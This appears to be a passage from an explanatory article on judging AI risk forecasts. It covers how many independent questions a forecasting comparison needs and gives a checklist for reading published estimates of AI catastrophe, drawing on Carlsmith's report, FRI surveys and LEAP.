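The evidence would favor the wrong forecaster about a quarter of the time, and would favor the right one by at least 20 to 1 slightly less than half the time. With 300 questions, the chance of reaching 20 to 1 for the right forecaster rises to 89%.

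The questions also have to be independent. If they came in groups of ten that depended on the same advances in AI, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, organisers would need about 86 × (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 241 questions to get as much information as from 86 independent ones. Recruiting more judges wouldn't solve this, because it wouldn't add outcomes. Nobody can observe 86 separate chances of an AI catastrophe, so the questions would have to cover smaller events, such as a serious accident at a particular company in a particular year.

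### Checks on a published estimate

Most readers of an AI risk estimate will never see an experiment like this one. They can still look for signs of particular mistakes:

- Find the exact event and date. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, with experts' 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. Extinction is the narrower event, so if the periods are similar, the disagreement is even larger than the numbers suggest.
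- See whether the organisers tried a second wording or answer format. If they didn't, the estimate may owe a lot to the way they asked, as it did when the public's median fell to one in 30 million.
- Find out how people came to take part. A panel of AI safety leaders and a broad survey of AI researchers can give very different answers before either sees any new evidence.
- Ask who chose the evidence and whether anyone argued the other side. Judges who hear only one adviser can end up both wrong and confident.
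- Look for the individual answers and the pooling rule. A single figure can hide two camps that disagree by a factor of 100.
- If the estimate comes from a chain of steps, multiply them. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave 1% overall, but the medians for their steps multiply to 0.2%. Medians don't have to multiply exactly, but a fivefold gap suggests that some people may have lost track of what each step assumed.
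- Check whether a different breakdown would give a different answer. *Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that Carlsmith's list of premises leads people to estimates that are too low, because it asks how humanity might avoid catastrophe rather than how it could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.
- Check what the judges' records cover. Success at forecasting geopolitics or AI benchmarks doesn't show skill at predicting harm from AI.
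- If the estimate changed after a discussion, look for a comparison group. Without one, the change may have come from the news or from answering twice.
- Don't read "the risk if X happens" as "the risk X causes". Alexander gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad, which makes a bad economy more likely after its victory even if its policies do no harm. Similarly, LEAP's experts gave a higher risk of catastrophe for rapid AI progress than for slow progress, but slowing AI down might not cut the risk by the full difference. Rivalry between countries could cause both rapid progress and catastrophe, and it might continue after a slowdown.
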